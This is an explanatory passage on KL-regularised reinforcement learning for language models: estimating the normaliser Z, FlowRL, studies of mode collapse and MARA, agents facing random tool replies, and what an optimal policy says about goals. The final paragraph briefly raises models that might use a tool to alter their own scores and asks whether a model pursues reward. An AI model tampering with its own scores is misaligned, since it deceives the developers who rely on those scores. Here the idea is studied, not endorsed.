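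Suppose resampling leaves three copies of "Since" and one of "Maybe", and one of the three goes on to the good answer. The final weights are 3.244 for the good answer, 0.439 for each of the other two "Since" copies and 1 for "Maybe". Their average is 1.280, so the estimate of Z becomes 1.639 × 1.280 = 2.10, and the algorithm returns the good answer with probability 0.63. Both figures are too high in this run. The estimate of Z is unbiased even if the twists are wrong, but poor twists make it noisier. If the proposal instead draws each token in proportion to π₀ × ψ and the twists are ideal, every run samples exactly from π\*.

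Zhao and colleagues train the twist function by raising ψ on the beginnings of texts drawn from π\* and lowering it on beginnings that the current twists favour. They usually have no exact samples from π\*, so they use complete texts weighted by their true rewards as an approximation. The average log of the estimated Z is a lower bound on log Z, and a single exact sample from π\* makes an upper bound possible. With these bounds, a developer can measure how far a trained model is from π\*.

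### Learning Z

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train a small network to predict log Z(x) from the prompt while they train the language model. The method comes from generative flow networks, which learn to build objects with probabilities proportional to a given reward. In its basic form, the loss for an answer is

[log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − βR(x, y) − log π₀(y|x)]²

The loss is zero for every answer only when π is π\* and the predicted Z is correct. If training in the example starts from the reference model with a guess of log Z = 0, the loss is (−2)² = 4 for the good answer and 0 for the bad one. Both losses are zero when log Z is 0.494 and the good answer has a probability of 45%.

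Zhu and colleagues use a version with a different optimum. Long answers made training unstable, so they divide both log-probabilities by the length of the answer. If every answer has 1,000 tokens, this has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by 1,000, so their β of 15 acts like 15,000. They also standardise the rewards within each group of eight answers. The gap between right and wrong is then about 3 if one answer is right and about 2 if four are. The final target is therefore much more concentrated than the one the basic formula gives with β = 15.

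### Do trained models keep their variety?

Rafailov and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) supports this with a proof that π\* gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective usually favours a narrow range of answers. At a KL weight of 0.001, which they describe as common, β is 1,000, and a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(100), or more than 10⁴³. The proof is correct, but an answer with positive probability may still never appear.

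If two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 9% of the time, another 1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. As β grows, the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero, and the probabilities of the two correct answers approach 90% and 10%.

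GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They asked it to choose randomly between 1 and 2 and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several KL weights and random seeds, the model ended up producing only one number in all but one of the ordinary training runs. In most of these runs it was 1, which the original model already favoured.

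The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes such collapse to the objective, regardless of the algorithm. The experiment supports only part of this claim. With equal rewards, the optimum would preserve the original model's odds between 1 and 2, so it would produce a single number only if the original model almost always did. It would never favour 2, yet some runs apparently collapsed to 2, so the training process must have contributed to the collapse in those runs.

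*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising expected reward, which a KL penalty counteracts only if the developer tunes it carefully. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Two answers with rewards of 2 and 1.2 would then have probabilities of 62.5% and 37.5%. A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, suggests that the update rule may be partly responsible and proposes one that provides only a finite amount of reinforcement.

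GX-Chen and colleagues change the target instead. Their method, MARA, picks the most common good answer as an anchor and raises the rewards of rarer good answers until all the good answers have the same probability under π\*. In the example with 9% and 1%, the rarer answer needs an extra reward of (log 9)/β, or 0.22 at β = 10. With MARA, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

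They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat, where the loss of variety was much smaller. GRPO and RLOO are standard reward-maximising algorithms, and a reward model that played no part in training scored the answers:

| Training | Reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
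| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for the number of distinct kinds of answer are about 0.25, so GRPO and RLOO show no clear loss on that measure. Semantic diversity fell under every method, including MARA, but the variety of word sequences rose under all of them, so whether training narrowed the model's answers depends on the measure.

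FlowRL was trained to preserve different lines of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues compared its accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with that of GRPO and PPO, another reward-maximising algorithm:

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7% | 43.3% | 38.3% | 48.4% |

GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of solutions to competition problems and gave FlowRL nearly twice PPO's score. FlowRL did not beat PPO on every benchmark, however; on AMC 2023, the 7B model solved 55% of problems with FlowRL and 63% with PPO. Without a correction for answers sampled from older versions of the model, the 7B model's average with FlowRL fell to 26.7%, below both PPO and GRPO, so aiming at a distribution does not by itself account for the improvement.

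*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this kind of training can move probability towards high-reward answers without disturbing what the model knows about other things. A model could therefore give nearly the same answer to a question every time and still keep most of its abilities. These experiments all used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they may not predict how much variety the largest current models lose.

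### Tools, users and chance

Conditioning and control give different results when something outside the model responds at random. If the model writes the command "Safe" or "Risky" and an external program runs the gamble, reweighting whole transcripts, including the program's replies, favours "Risky", just as it did for the original planner.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) studies agents whose internal workings the developer cannot access, and proves that KL-penalised training is equivalent to Bayesian inference over whole sequences of states. The proof requires that the agent can produce the target distribution. This requirement fails if the state includes a random reply to the agent, because the target changes the odds of that reply and no choice of tokens can reproduce that change.

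Training on successful transcripts can introduce this error even without explicit conditioning. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret methods that keep high-reward samples and train on them as approximating a target distribution by minimising KL(π\*||π). This works well for answers the model writes by itself, but an agent that calls tools risks copying lucky choices, just as a return-conditioned model does. A particle method also favours lucky choices if it resamples after a tool replies without first averaging over the possible replies.

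### What the optimum says about goals

If a model matched π\* exactly, its outputs would show which answers its training favoured, but not how it produces them. A developer could get the same distribution by rejection sampling from the reference model, without changing the model itself. A trained network with the same outputs might represent the reward and choose answers to increase it, or it might have learned habits that produce those answers without representing the reward.

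As with the agent choosing between Safe and Risky, an observer can infer a reward function from the outputs only if they know β and the default behaviour, which here is the reference model. In the first example, training raised the probability of the good answer from 10% to 45%. This implies a reward difference of 1 if β was 2, or 0.2 if β was 10.

Being able to fit a reward to a language model is also not evidence that the model has a goal, because some reward fits any model π that gives positive probability to the same answers as its reference π₀. Such a model is optimal for the reward (1/β) log(π/π₀), however it came to behave as it does. Rafailov and colleagues use this fact to treat the language model as an implicit reward model. The fitted reward describes how training changed the probabilities of answers. It need not match the reward that developers used, and if the developers' reward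 has heavy-tailed errors, a high score on it may not reflect anything they value.

The formula also applies separately to each prompt, so two models could match π\* on every training prompt and still behave differently on a new one, for example when a tool lets them alter their own scores. To learn whether a model pursues reward in such a case, researchers would have to test it there or examine how it computes its answers.
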